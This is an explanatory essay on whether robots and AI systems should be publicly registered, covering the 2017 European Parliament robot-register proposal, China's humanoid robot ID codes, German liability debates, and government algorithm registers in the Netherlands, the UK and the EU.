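# Should autonomous robots and AI systems be entered in a public register?

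## What robot register did the European Parliament propose in 2017, and has anyone built one?

A register is an official list of entries about machines, systems, uses or operators, open to the public or only to authorities. States have long kept such lists for ships, cars and companies. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a register of "advanced robots". The resolution became better known for suggesting that some robots might one day be "electronic persons", legally responsible for making good the damage they cause. The EU never set up the register. The closest equivalent is a Chinese scheme of 2026 that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code, but published descriptions of it don't include the financial part of the Parliament's plan, which was the most original.

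### What a register can record

Whoever designs a register has to decide what goes into it, who may read it and what legal effect an entry has. Existing registers differ on all three. Car registration links a plate to one vehicle and its keeper. In Germany the authorities also record the insurer, and a person hurt in a crash can ask them for both names, but someone who is merely curious cannot. The German commercial register lists businesses, and anyone may look them up. A limited company (GmbH) does not exist as such until the court has entered it in this register, which lawyers call constitutive registration. Many other entries in the same register are declaratory, meaning that they only record facts. When a GmbH appoints a new managing director, for example, the appointment takes effect at once and is recorded afterwards.

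The EU's drone rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, mostly register people and firms. The operator of a small drone registers with a national authority and puts the number it receives on every drone in its fleet. This is generally required for drones of 250 grams or more. It is also required for lighter drones with a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless they count as toys. Two drones with the same operator therefore carry the same number, which officials can use to find out who is responsible for a drone but not to learn about the drone itself. Only drones risky enough to need a certified design are registered individually, as aircraft are.

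A robot register could follow any of these patterns, depending on who will use it. Someone knocked down by a delivery robot needs the name of a person or firm that can pay compensation. A safety authority tracing a faulty batch needs model and serial numbers, and may not need to know who owns the machines until it has found them.

### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots, above all on who pays when a robot causes damage. An annex recommended what the directive should contain. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. The Commission may refuse such a request but must give its reasons (EU Reporter, 2017).

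In paragraph 2 Parliament called for a "comprehensive Union system of registration of advanced robots", to apply "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". It left the Commission to work out which categories those were and to look into whether a new EU agency for robotics and AI should run the register. According to the annex, the register's purpose was traceability and making the other recommendations easier to carry out. Parliament did not settle in either place who could read the entries, and a register for tracing robots after an accident could work even if only the authorities had access.

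The register would have covered physical machines, but not programs without a body. Parliament's features of a "smart robot" included autonomy gained through sensors or data exchange, behaviour that adapts to the surroundings, and "at least a minor physical support". Learning from experience was optional. In the debate on the day before the vote, Michał Boni, a member who spoke for the civil liberties committee, went further and asked for the possibility to register and monitor all artificial intelligence (transcript in European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok*, 2017).

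Paragraph 59(e) contains a more unusual proposal, which makes sense only alongside the ideas on compensation around it. Starting from the model of motor insurance, Parliament suggested that makers or owners of certain robots might have to insure them, and that a fund could pay where no insurance existed. As an incentive, 59(c) suggested limiting the liability of a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a compensation fund. Suppose the maker and the owner of a warehouse robot have both paid in, and the robot wrecks a visitor's van. The visitor may now be able to claim only up to the fund's limit, and would want to know that limit in advance.

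Under Parliament's proposal, each robot would have an individual registration number linked to an entry in "a specific Union register". Anyone interacting with the robot could look up what kind of fund covered it, the limit of the fund's liability for property damage, and who had contributed to the fund and in what role, much as a supplier checks a limited company's capital before granting it credit. The limit concerned property because Parliament had insisted, in paragraph 52, that victims of other kinds of damage should not receive less merely because a non-human agent had caused it.

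In paragraph 59(d), Parliament left open whether there would be one general fund for all smart robots or one for each category, so thousands of individual numbers could have led to the same fund. It also did not explain whether the "specific" register for funds was the same as the general register in paragraph 2. The two could be separate, since tracing a machine and publicizing the money behind it require different entries and serve different readers.

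Paragraph 59(f) lists electronic personhood as a separate option, "in the long run", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Parliament did not connect it with the register. Entry under 59(e) would have been declaratory, recording an existing link between a robot and a fund. The resolution does not mention a constitutive register, in which the entry itself would make a robot a person.

In paragraph 59, Parliament only asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions, including the number linked to a fund and the electronic person, when it assesses the impact of a future law. Neither of these two is in the annex. Paragraph 56 states that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In April 2018, 162 experts attacked the resolution in an open letter. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Social Democrat who had drafted the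 resolution, answered, according to Agence Europe, that Parliament had simply asked the Commission to analyse the legal questions. That is a fair description of its position on electronic persons, but Parliament had gone further on registration, since both paragraph 2 and the annex call for its introduction.

### From the draft to the vote

The first draft, dated 31 May 2016, went further than the adopted text. In *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) proposed a registration system for advanced robots without the words "where relevant and necessary", although the Commission would still set the criteria for which robots it covered. The draft also called outright for a European agency that "should" manage the register, whereas under the adopted text an agency "could" manage it if one were created.

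Parliament kept the draft's passage on the public register of funds almost word for word, but narrowed both the role of the fund and the legal status of electronic persons. In the draft, the fund could compensate victims, make investments in the robot's interest, and receive donations or payments the robot earned for its services, which is close to giving the robot a bank account. Parliament deleted everything but compensation. Paragraph 59(b) still reads that the fund "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation", but no "but also" follows. Parliament also removed the draft's "specific rights and obligations" for electronic persons, keeping only the duty to make good damage.

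Another edit reversed Delvaux's claim that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsibility other parties should bear. In the final version, the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy, and the sentence placing responsibility with humans is new. A register linked to a fund fits either version, but it matters less in the final one because there is always a person to claim against as well as a fund.

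The draft would also have required companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using them in place of people, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. These figures would have served taxation and labour policy, but they would not have identified individual robots. The adopted annex does not include this requirement.

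Sources disagree on the vote. EU Reporter, which carried the text of the press release, and a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2017) both give 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions for the resolution itself. *Civil law rules on robotics*, an entry in the European Parliament's database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, also for the resolution, with no explanation of the difference. The totals also differ, at 604 and 609 members. Parltrack, a site that compiles the Parliament's records, lists 28 separate roll calls on the report, including one on the second part of paragraph 2, so the Observatory's figures may belong to another of these ballots, though this is a guess. The 396 figure has better support, and the majority was large on either count.

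### Objections and the Commission's answer

Industry disliked the register from the start. EUnited Robotics, a European association of robot makers, argued in a statement quoted by The Robot Report that compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and "a complicated system of registration" would bring huge costs and enormous bureaucracy for small and medium-sized firms. It also expected that, for the next ten to fifteen years, the makers and operators of any robot on the market could be held to account. The cost objection has some force against a register of every advanced robot, but less against the adopted wording, which lets the Commission limit registration to categories where it is worthwhile. The accountability objection is stronger, because if there is always a responsible company to sue, the victim mainly needs its name, which a plate or serial number would be enough to trace.

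In the plenary debate, the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, was noncommittal. He said that EU law on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was evaluating its product liability rules. He added that Parliament's proposals needed broader consultation and a closer study of their consequences before anyone could say whether new laws were necessary.

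The Commission replied formally on 16 May 2017. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling in the National Law Review, the Commission judged a robotics agency unnecessary and offered a high-level advisory body instead. It would look further at the criteria for a "smart robot" and decide whether regulation needed common definitions. On liability, it pointed to its evaluation of the product liability directive and promised to assess regimes that assign liability according to risk. The summary lists plans for driverless cars, medical robots, technical standards and research funding, but mentions neither registration nor electronic persons. That omission is only weak evidence that the Commission's reply left them out too. Still, the reply was discouraging for the register, which depended on criteria the Commission was unsure it needed and for which Parliament had suggested an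 agency the Commission did not want.

In mid-2019, the Commission had still not released the legislative proposal Parliament had requested, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019). The Commission's April 2018 communication on AI dealt mainly with investment, skills and the ethical and legal framework, and its February 2020 white paper proposed duties for high-risk uses of AI. Neither included a register of individual robots or a legal status for them. The 2024 AI Act does provide for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, but its entries describe systems, not individual machines.

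Drones are the exception, and Parliament treated them separately even in 2017. In paragraph 30 of the resolution, it asked the Commission to examine compulsory tracking and identification that would show a drone's position in real time. The need to find the person in charge was obvious because a drone can fly away, and tracking drones didn't require first defining a smart robot.

In November 2020, Andra Keay, who led the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, made a similar case for robots on the ground. Keay's Robohub article *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) proposed licence plates for robots in public spaces, showing the robot's identity and the organisation responsible for it, and access to a database of owners and operators. The idea came from a set of British principles of robotics, first developed in 2010, one of which holds that it should be possible to find out who is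 responsible for any robot. The registry would work like a car register, with no fund and no new legal status. The association was preparing to propose it to the incoming US administration as one of several policy suggestions.

### China's codes for humanoid robots

China has gone furthest in practice. In the spring of 2026, a technical committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform in Beijing to track humanoid robots from production to recycling. According to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026), the first 2 characters of each code stand for the country of origin, the next 4 for the manufacturer and the following 6 for the product model. The last 17 are a serial number that identifies the individual robot. By early June the platform covered more than 100 Chinese companies and had issued identifiers for over 200 models and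 more than 28,000 robots. *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites a market report that put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at only about 17,000, so the codes must cover more than one year's output or include robots that have yet to leave the factory.

According to Guangming Daily, anyone who meets a robot in the street can scan its code with a phone and see details such as the manufacturer, model and production date. In Hubei province, where a pilot was under way in May, Chen and Liu found that the robot's number also links to maintenance records, the settings it has worked in, and current data on joint wear, battery status and accuracy. Liu Chuanhou, chief operating officer of the innovation centre running the pilot, expected users to consult the operating logs after a breakdown to find the fault and determine liability. Buyers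 of used robots could check the service history without testing the machine again.

It is unclear how official the "ID cards" were by the summer. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes the specification as mandating codes for all humanoid robots, but refers to the "ID cards" themselves as a future step. The Hubei centre was also waiting for national standards before it began official numbering. According to Guangming Daily, this was because only group standards existed so far, while mandatory national standards and industry standards were in preparation. In China, associations issue group standards and firms adopt them voluntarily. More than 30 leading humanoid robot companies and a number of cities, including Beijing and Wuhan, had signed agreements to join.

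The Chinese scheme comes close to paragraph 2 of the 2017 resolution and its annex. It registers individual machines of one category for traceability, and anyone with a phone can read part of the entry. But it does not do what Parliament had in mind in 59(e). The 29-character code has no field for an owner, an operator or an insurer, and none of the three accounts mentions insurance or a compensation fund anywhere on the platform. According to Guangming Daily, the manufacturer code makes it "immediately clear who is responsible", which may be true for a manufacturing defect. But if a humanoid hurts someone because its operator sent it into a crowd or its owner skipped the maintenance, the scan leads the injured person to a manufacturer that may owe them nothing. The logs might later show who was at fault, if the injured person can get access to them. Guangming Daily also lists further standards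 under development for identity recognition, product certification and electronic geofencing, which keeps a robot inside a set area, but none for insurance.

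## Does compensation for damage by robots depend on a register?

An injured person can use China's codes to find a manufacturer, whereas Parliament's register would have led them to a fund. The argument for such a register comes from liability law, and German-speaking lawyers have debated it at length. Supporters argue, roughly, that a robot that makes its own decisions can cause damage even when its maker, owner and user all did what they should, and the victim still needs someone who can pay. A fund attached to the robot could pay, or the robot itself could, if the law allowed it to own and owe money. But people can rely on that money only if they know that it exists and how much there is, so supporters want the robot and its fund entered in a public register.

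Victims can be compensated even if the robot has no legal status and there is no public list of funds, but they need some way to trace the robot to a person or firm that pays. A register is a good way to do this, though not the only one.

### Damage that is nobody's fault

Under German law, people generally owe compensation only for damage they caused through fault. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, is the exception and applies, for example, to the keeper of a car. Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law in Frankfurt, argues that software increasingly causes damage that neither kind of liability covers.

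Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, counts software as autonomous if it has to choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria, and behaves in ways a programmer can correct but cannot predict or explain afterwards. It does not have to learn by itself. If a firm uses such software to carry out a contract and the software makes a mistake, the customer bears the loss as long as the firm can show that it breached no duty of its own. If the firm had used an employee instead, section 278 of the German Civil Code would have made it liable for the employee's breach. Teubner thinks equal treatment requires the firm to be liable for the software's mistake as well.

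In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Marietta Auer (2019), another German legal scholar, denies that an uncompensated loss is a gap. She points out that damages are the exception in law, and that most harm is probably borne by whoever suffers it because the law treats it as an accident. Liability for software depends on the care a firm owed in programming and using it, and Auer expects the rules on this to become stricter and more objective as systems grow more complex. This seems right as a description of the law, but it doesn't settle what the law should be. Legislators have sometimes decided that victims should not have to bear accidental losses, as they did when they made car keepers liable.

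A working group of Germany's state justice ministries took a position closer to Auer's than to Teubner's. It found that making and selling an autonomous system is not in itself a "special danger" that would justify new strict liability (Justiz NRW, 2019). If victims have trouble proving a defect, the law could reverse the burden of proof for that product, and it might allow autonomous cars on the road only if they carry a black box. The group accepted that products that keep learning in use could blur who is responsible, but the experts it consulted did not expect any in medicine in the foreseeable future.

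Some of the group's reasons apply only to certain machines. It rejected strict liability for hospitals using autonomous devices partly because regulators approve such devices and patients agree to the treatment after being told of the risks. Pedestrians sharing a pavement with a delivery robot have not agreed to the risks it poses. So there may well be a fairly narrow gap for some robots, which lawmakers would have to look for product by product.

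### Who pays, and does the robot need legal status?

German law already provides compensation for damage by cars without making the car an electronic person. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, or from a compensation fund if someone caused the damage on purpose. Justiz NRW concluded that the victim therefore always has a claim against someone who can pay, and that this system would also work for autonomous cars, provided that the same claims exist after a hacker attack.

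Teubner wants to go further and give software agents partial legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold some legal rights or duties without being a full legal person. The company would still be liable for the software's wrongful decision, which *Digital Personhood?* (Teubner, 2018) treats as a breach "for which the company must stand". Partial legal capacity allows the decision to be attributed to the agent, so that the operator can be liable for it even if the operator did nothing wrong. The software needs no money of its own, so a register would have no fund to publish, and Teubner does not ask for a register in either text.

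Only one part of Teubner's theory might need something like a register. Where many algorithms are so entangled that nobody can tell which of them caused the damage, Teubner wants the law to create "risk pools" whose compulsory members are liable together. The operator of a pool would presumably need a list of members to bill them, but Teubner does not discuss how to compile one.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), which advised the federal government, reached a similar result in its October 2019 opinion without relying on partial legal capacity. Following the model of section 278, it recommended that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human assistant be liable as if it had used the human. It advised against pursuing the idea of the electronic person. It considered treating humans and machines as equivalent ethically indefensible, and it argued that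 if the electronic person was merely a new type of company, it would solve none of the problems. Neither objection concerns registration, so someone could accept both and still want robots registered.

Other critics concentrate on incentives. Teubner compares a software agent to a human representative who signs contracts for someone else. Human representatives who exceed their authority may have to pay for it, which gives them a reason not to. Auer asks why anyone would program software to respond to a threat against its fictional capital when they could program it not to exceed its authority. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, argues in *Robot, Inc.* (2019) that if the robot's own assets cover the damage, its maker and user pay less of it, even though they are the ones who could have made the robot safer or used it more carefully. Thomas Riehm, a law professor in Passau,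 also rejects a digital legal personality in *Nein zur ePerson!* (2020).

Wagner's point applies to capped funds as well as to electronic persons. It does not apply to Teubner's version, in which the operator stays liable, and it would be much weaker if makers and users had to pay premiums that rose with the damage their robots did.

Müller (2019) observes in *Kommt die E-Person?* that contract and liability law only makes sense if there are assets to pay debts. A robot has none, so someone has to supply them. But insurance and funds fit easily into existing liability law, and Müller thinks that once they are in place, making the robot an "electronic person" would add nothing.

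In *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* (2021), Doris Forster and Janika Rieder favour a separate category of electronic person alongside natural and legal persons, with only the rights and duties that are useful for dealing with robots. It would cover cases in which no human is liable, and it would settle who has made a declaration when a robot concludes a contract. They describe how the money for compensation could come from compulsory insurance or from a fund into which the producer and the operator pay, an idea for which they cite the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck (2013). They reject putting each robot into a special limited company, because that would add company-law problems to the existing ones.

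Forster and Rieder also describe a case from ancient Ionia in which people sued a river for flooding their land. The river lost, and ferry fares covered the fine. They take the case to show how much ideas of who can be a legal subject have changed over time. It supports Müller's view at least as well, because the money came from the passengers.

The best-known attack on the electronic person is the open letter that robotics researchers, industry figures, lawyers, doctors and ethicists addressed to the European Commission in April 2018. The signatories considered modelling the new status on a natural person, a company or a trust. Treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights. The company model doesn't fit a robot that is supposed to answer for itself, because a company is represented and directed by people. An Anglo-American trust would still need a human trustee. The French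 lawyer Nathalie Nevejans, who signed the letter, had already advised the European Parliament against the idea in a 2016 study for its legal affairs committee, partly because a legal person can act only through people.

The letter opposes only paragraph 59(f), on electronic persons, of the 2017 resolution. It does not mention the register, so someone could sign it and still want every delivery robot to carry a registered number.

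### Proposals that do require registration

The idea of linking compensation to registration predates the European debate. In 1996 the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing registry" for intelligent software in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. Developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium based on its risk, which would generally be higher for more intelligent programs. The registry would pay for damage that a certified program was involved in causing, regardless of who was at fault. Karnow hoped that others would refuse to deal with uncertified programs, which would give developers a reason to join. The registry would act as an insurer and list what it covers, without making the programs legal persons.

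In Germany, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner's 2004 paper *A legal analysis of human and electronic agents* proposes an "electronic person" with limited liability, together with an agent register and liability funds. Because a program could owe no more than the amount in its fund, in their view the other party to a contract would need the register to find out which program it is dealing with and what money backs it. The register could also show which contracts the program may conclude for its principal.

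The most detailed design is in Cornelius Kleiner's Freiburg dissertation, *Die elektronische Person* (2021), which proposes a new kind of legal person for autonomous systems, formed through application and entry in a register. Kleiner discusses whether the entry should be constitutive (creating the legal person) or declaratory (recording one that already exists). If it is constitutive, as it is for a German limited company, an unregistered system can't owe anything, and a victim has to claim from someone else. Kleiner therefore deals separately with liability before registration. To fund compensation, Kleiner examines a payment by the applicant, assets that build up with the system's success, a guarantor, a duty to top up the assets, and compulsory insurance, either in place of assets or for dangerous systems.

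A duty to register robots can be proposed without making them electronic persons. At a conference in 2021, the Hamburg lawyer Lina Ganseforth discussed damage that cannot be attributed to anyone. *Brauchen wir eine ePerson im deutschen Recht?* (Ganseforth 2021) lists a duty to insure and register robots as one possible solution, separate from strict liability, a black box and the robot's own liability. Ganseforth does not endorse a register, however, and concludes that traditional legal instruments are adequate.

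The need for a public register therefore depends on the earlier choice of who is liable. If the robot itself is liable and has limited assets, the people who deal with it must be able to look it up. If an operator or insurer with unlimited or ample means is liable, they mostly need to know the name of that operator or insurer.

Forster and Rieder, who otherwise support electronic personhood, report an objection to the register itself from the law professor Martin Ebers. He argues that in some cases it is impossible to locate the AI, and that a "machine register" (Maschinenregister) would not simply solve this. One can screw a plate onto a robot on wheels, but a program may run in several copies on rented servers, and it isn't obvious which copy would be registered. Ebers also doubts that a fund reliably protects victims against insolvency, which seems fair if the maker still owes contributions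 when it becomes insolvent.

Patrick Schwarzkopf, who headed the robotics department of the German engineering association VDMA, told Reuters in June 2016 that Parliament's draft would be "very bureaucratic" and would stunt the development of robotics. He thought electronic persons might come in 50 years, but not in ten. The burden would depend on what each entry contains. Recording a serial number and the name of an insurer would take little work. Tracking every contributor to each robot's fund, and the balance left after each claim, would take much more.

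### A burnt-down shop

A hypothetical case shows what a register can and can't do for a victim. A delivery robot's battery catches fire outside a shop, and the shop burns down. Nobody is hurt, but the property damage comes to €500,000.

Suppose the law requires a registered fund for every robot, and this robot's fund pays no more than €200,000. The shopkeeper looks up the number, finds the fund and collects €200,000. Contributors to the fund may still owe the other €300,000. But if paying in limits their liability, as Parliament suggested in 2017, the rest of the loss stays with the shopkeeper or the shopkeeper's fire insurer. The register showed the limit in advance, but this is of little use to someone who never chose to deal with the robot. It would be more useful to a restaurant thinking of hiring the robot.

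The shopkeeper does better under compulsory insurance with a number plate, as for cars. An authority looks up the plate in a register closed to the public and gives the shopkeeper the insurer's name. If the operator is strictly liable and the policy covers at least €1 million, the insurer pays the full €500,000. Strict liability is essential because liability insurance pays only what the insured person owes. Without strict liability, an operator who was not at fault would owe nothing, and neither would the insurer.

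If the maker is strictly liable instead, it pays €500,000, and the shopkeeper does not need a register as long as the maker's name is on the robot.

Suppose the robot carries no name or number and has rolled away before anyone notices the fire. The shopkeeper gets nothing under any of the three arrangements, unless a camera or a customer waiting for a delivery provides a clue. The robot may be in a register, but without a mark nobody can find the entry. Making the robot an electronic person would not help, because nobody could find it to claim the money. A general fund for damage by unidentified robots would help, and would be most useful where registration has failed. EU law already requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of unidentified vehicles, within certain limits.

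Finally, suppose the robot is properly marked but its maker is insolvent, and creditors receive 5 cents for every euro owed. Under strict liability, the maker then pays the shopkeeper only €25,000. The operator's insurer still pays in full. The fund also pays in full, up to its limit, as long as its money was paid in beforehand and is separate from the maker's.

| What the shopkeeper recovers (invented figures) | Marked robot, solvent maker | Unmarked robot | Marked robot, insolvent maker |
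|---|---|---|---|
| Registered fund, capped at €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Compulsory insurance with number plate | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Strict liability of the maker | €500,000 | €0 | €25,000 |

Making the robot a legal person changes none of these amounts. A robot that owns €200,000 and owes €500,000 leaves the shopkeeper in the same position as the capped fund does. The plate and the register entry are worth up to €500,000 to the shopkeeper, whether or not the robot is a legal person.

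### EU law since 2020

Parliament abandoned the idea of the electronic person in October 2020. Its resolution on civil liability for AI takes the position that AI systems have no legal personality. It asked for operators of high-risk AI to be strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, with compulsory insurance to cover that liability. It also opposed using a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance. Under these rules, the shopkeeper would have recovered the full loss if the legislature had classed delivery robots as high-risk.

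The Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. Its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

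That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of fault. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. This deals with much of the problem Teubner described, but only for damage caused by a defect.

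The directive also deals with missing and insolvent makers, without a register of machines. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. A distributor becomes liable if it is asked to name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, and cannot do so within a month. If all the liable firms are insolvent, member states may choose to compensate victims through a special scheme. To use any of these rules, a victim must know which product did the damage, or at least who sold it.

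The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the shopkeeper could not claim for the stock, although the tenant of the flat upstairs could claim for burnt furniture. In Germany, the shopkeeper would have to rely on ordinary tort law, under which the maker is not liable if it shows that it was not at fault. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill that would transpose the directive and replace the Product Liability Act of 1989, but neither the directive nor the bill is aimed at firms that merely operate robots. Unless the robot counts as a motor vehicle or some other special rule applies, a German operator who has taken proper care owes the shopkeeper nothing, and naming the operator in a register would not change that.

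## Do registers of government and high-risk AI inform the public?

The shopkeeper in the last example knows that a robot started the fire, but someone who is refused a benefit or picked out for a fraud inspection often doesn't know that software played a part. Since 2020, cities and governments have tried to address this by publishing algorithm registers, which describe the algorithms they use. The registers are meant to let citizens, journalists and regulators see which systems affect people. They list systems rather than individual machines, and don't cover insurance or funds.

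Registers of government and high-risk AI have so far been more useful to journalists and auditors than to the people the systems affect. Their main weakness has been missing entries. The EU's database is much larger and is backed by law, but it also has some large gaps.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki put their registers online in September 2020, using a template developed with the Finnish company Saidot. Each began with a handful of systems. Helsinki's were mostly chatbots, while Amsterdam's included a model that helped staff decide which reports of illegal holiday lets to investigate first. An entry explains what the system is for, which data it uses and how it processes them, what the city has done about discrimination and other risks, and how people supervise the system. It also gives a contact address for questions and comments.

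An Amsterdam landlord could therefore find out before an inspection that the city used a model to rank reports, and roughly what went into the ranking. The register did not include the scores of particular flats or a procedure for contesting them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed both registers in a 2020 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, and thought other cities could learn from them. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied digital welfare states first-hand, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They agreed that the registers contained useful information about how cities use AI, but objected to treating a small selection of systems, described without political context, as a model for governing AI. They called this "ethics theater". A tidy entry can make a system look settled and legitimate when people might still want to debate whether the city should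 use it at all.

This criticism seems right that listing systems doesn't give anyone a veto over them, just as car registers don't let pedestrians decide who may drive. But it seems to undervalue registers a little, because it is difficult to campaign against a system without knowing that it exists. The criticism is strongest where an authority chooses which systems to list, since the authority can leave out the ones people would oppose.

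### Missing entries in the Netherlands and Britain

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible benefit fraud, partly because the state disclosed too little about how it worked. A national register followed in December 2022, where ministries, agencies, provinces and municipalities can list their algorithms.

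In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. No law required registration at the time. The 433 systems included experiments, which are less urgent to publish, so the 5 per cent figure somewhat understates coverage of systems that affected people. Even so, anyone who took the register for a full list of the government's AI would have been badly misled. The total number of entries did not show how much AI central government used either, because the register also held simpler, rule-based algorithms and many municipal ones.

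Britain's register is known by the name of its template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which dates from November 2021. The government made it mandatory for departments in February 2024, by policy rather than statute, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. All ministerial and non-ministerial departments must publish records, and so must agencies and similar bodies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting people, and tools that interact with the public directly, such as a chatbot on a government website.

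Whether a tool needs a record depends on how an authority uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if an archive uses it on old documents, but it probably needs one if a department uses it on paper application forms, because it may read some people's handwriting worse than others' and so affect their chances. The duty mostly excludes models that inform general policy and a civil servant's occasional use of an AI assistant to summarise a meeting.

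The exemptions follow freedom of information law. A department is supposed to publish what it would release if someone requested the full record. It can usually describe sensitive details more vaguely instead of leaving them out, and it may omit the whole record only if it could not even confirm to a requester that the tool exists. The policy warns against using commercial confidentiality too freely, since firms that sell such tools to public bodies should expect this much openness.

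The police are a much bigger gap. In its *Response* to a freedom of information request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said that forces are operationally independent and do not have to complete the standard. It had received two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from the West Midlands. Local councils don't have to publish records either, though the government recommends it.

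Departments were slow to register their AI systems. According to Computer Weekly, the register held seven records in March 2024, just a month after the government announced the duty, and only eight of the 32 bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey said they were always or usually compliant. In November the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the announcement. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, conceded that the public sector had not taken the need for transparency seriously enough.

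There were 33 records by January 2025. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, concluded that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust, and asked DSIT for an update on each department's compliance within six months. DSIT accepted that it had more to do to be "demonstrably trustworthy". The government had also made compliance with the standard a requirement in its guidance on approving digital spending, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that February.

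Publication then sped up. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service counted 26 new records from central government over the preceding months, plus ten from devolved and local authorities (*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). The total had passed 70 by July, according to *Public Sector*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Clark, 2025). It reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article also reports that the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool covered by the duty that departments had identified as of March that year.

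This is real progress, but the promise covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, and it excluded their agencies. Outsiders cannot easily check for other tools. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, the government accepted that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". The Dutch auditors could calculate a percentage because they had asked for the total, but Britain has 125 records and no known total to compare them with.

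### Who reads the entries?

There is little evidence that people affected by a system look it up in a register. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that people in the UK are still often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. The committee looked at private companies as well as the state, so its finding doesn't directly assess the ATRS, but it suggests that a list on a government website reaches few of the people affected by the systems on it.

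The documented readers of these registers are reporters, auditors and members of parliament, and much of what they did was count the entries. These counts have been useful. Embarrassment over empty registers probably did more to fill the British one than any individual reader's complaint, although the spending rules will have helped.

Journalists and campaigners have often needed methods other than consulting registers to find out how a system affects people. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in claims for benefit advances. The model flagged people at uneven rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that keeps its own register of automated tools in government, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information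 request. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), an international survey by the Global Partnership on AI, catalogues unofficial registers kept by universities and civil society groups alongside the official ones.

An official entry could still have made that request easier, because the charity would have known which tool to ask about. But British departments are only required to publish a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage. By then they have usually chosen the tool and often paid for it, so the public has little say in whether to build it, much as Cath and Jansen feared.

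A central list at least spares readers a search. Australia instead requires each federal agency to publish a general statement about its use of AI. A year after this became mandatory, researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many of the statements were hard to find or contained little of substance, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

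### The EU database

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the high-risk AI systems listed in its Annex III to be registered in a database. These include systems for selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and marking exams. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it in a professional activity.

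Under Article 49, providers register themselves and their systems before putting the systems on the market. Public authorities then register their own use of the systems. Article 71 requires the Commission to run the database and make most of it public and easy to search. Annex VIII lists what each entry contains.

| Who registers | What the entry contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Name and contact details, purpose, data used and operating logic in brief, whether it is still on sale, countries, instructions for use | Anyone |
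| Provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk | A shorter entry, with the legal ground for the exception | Anyone |
| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Its name, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Anyone |
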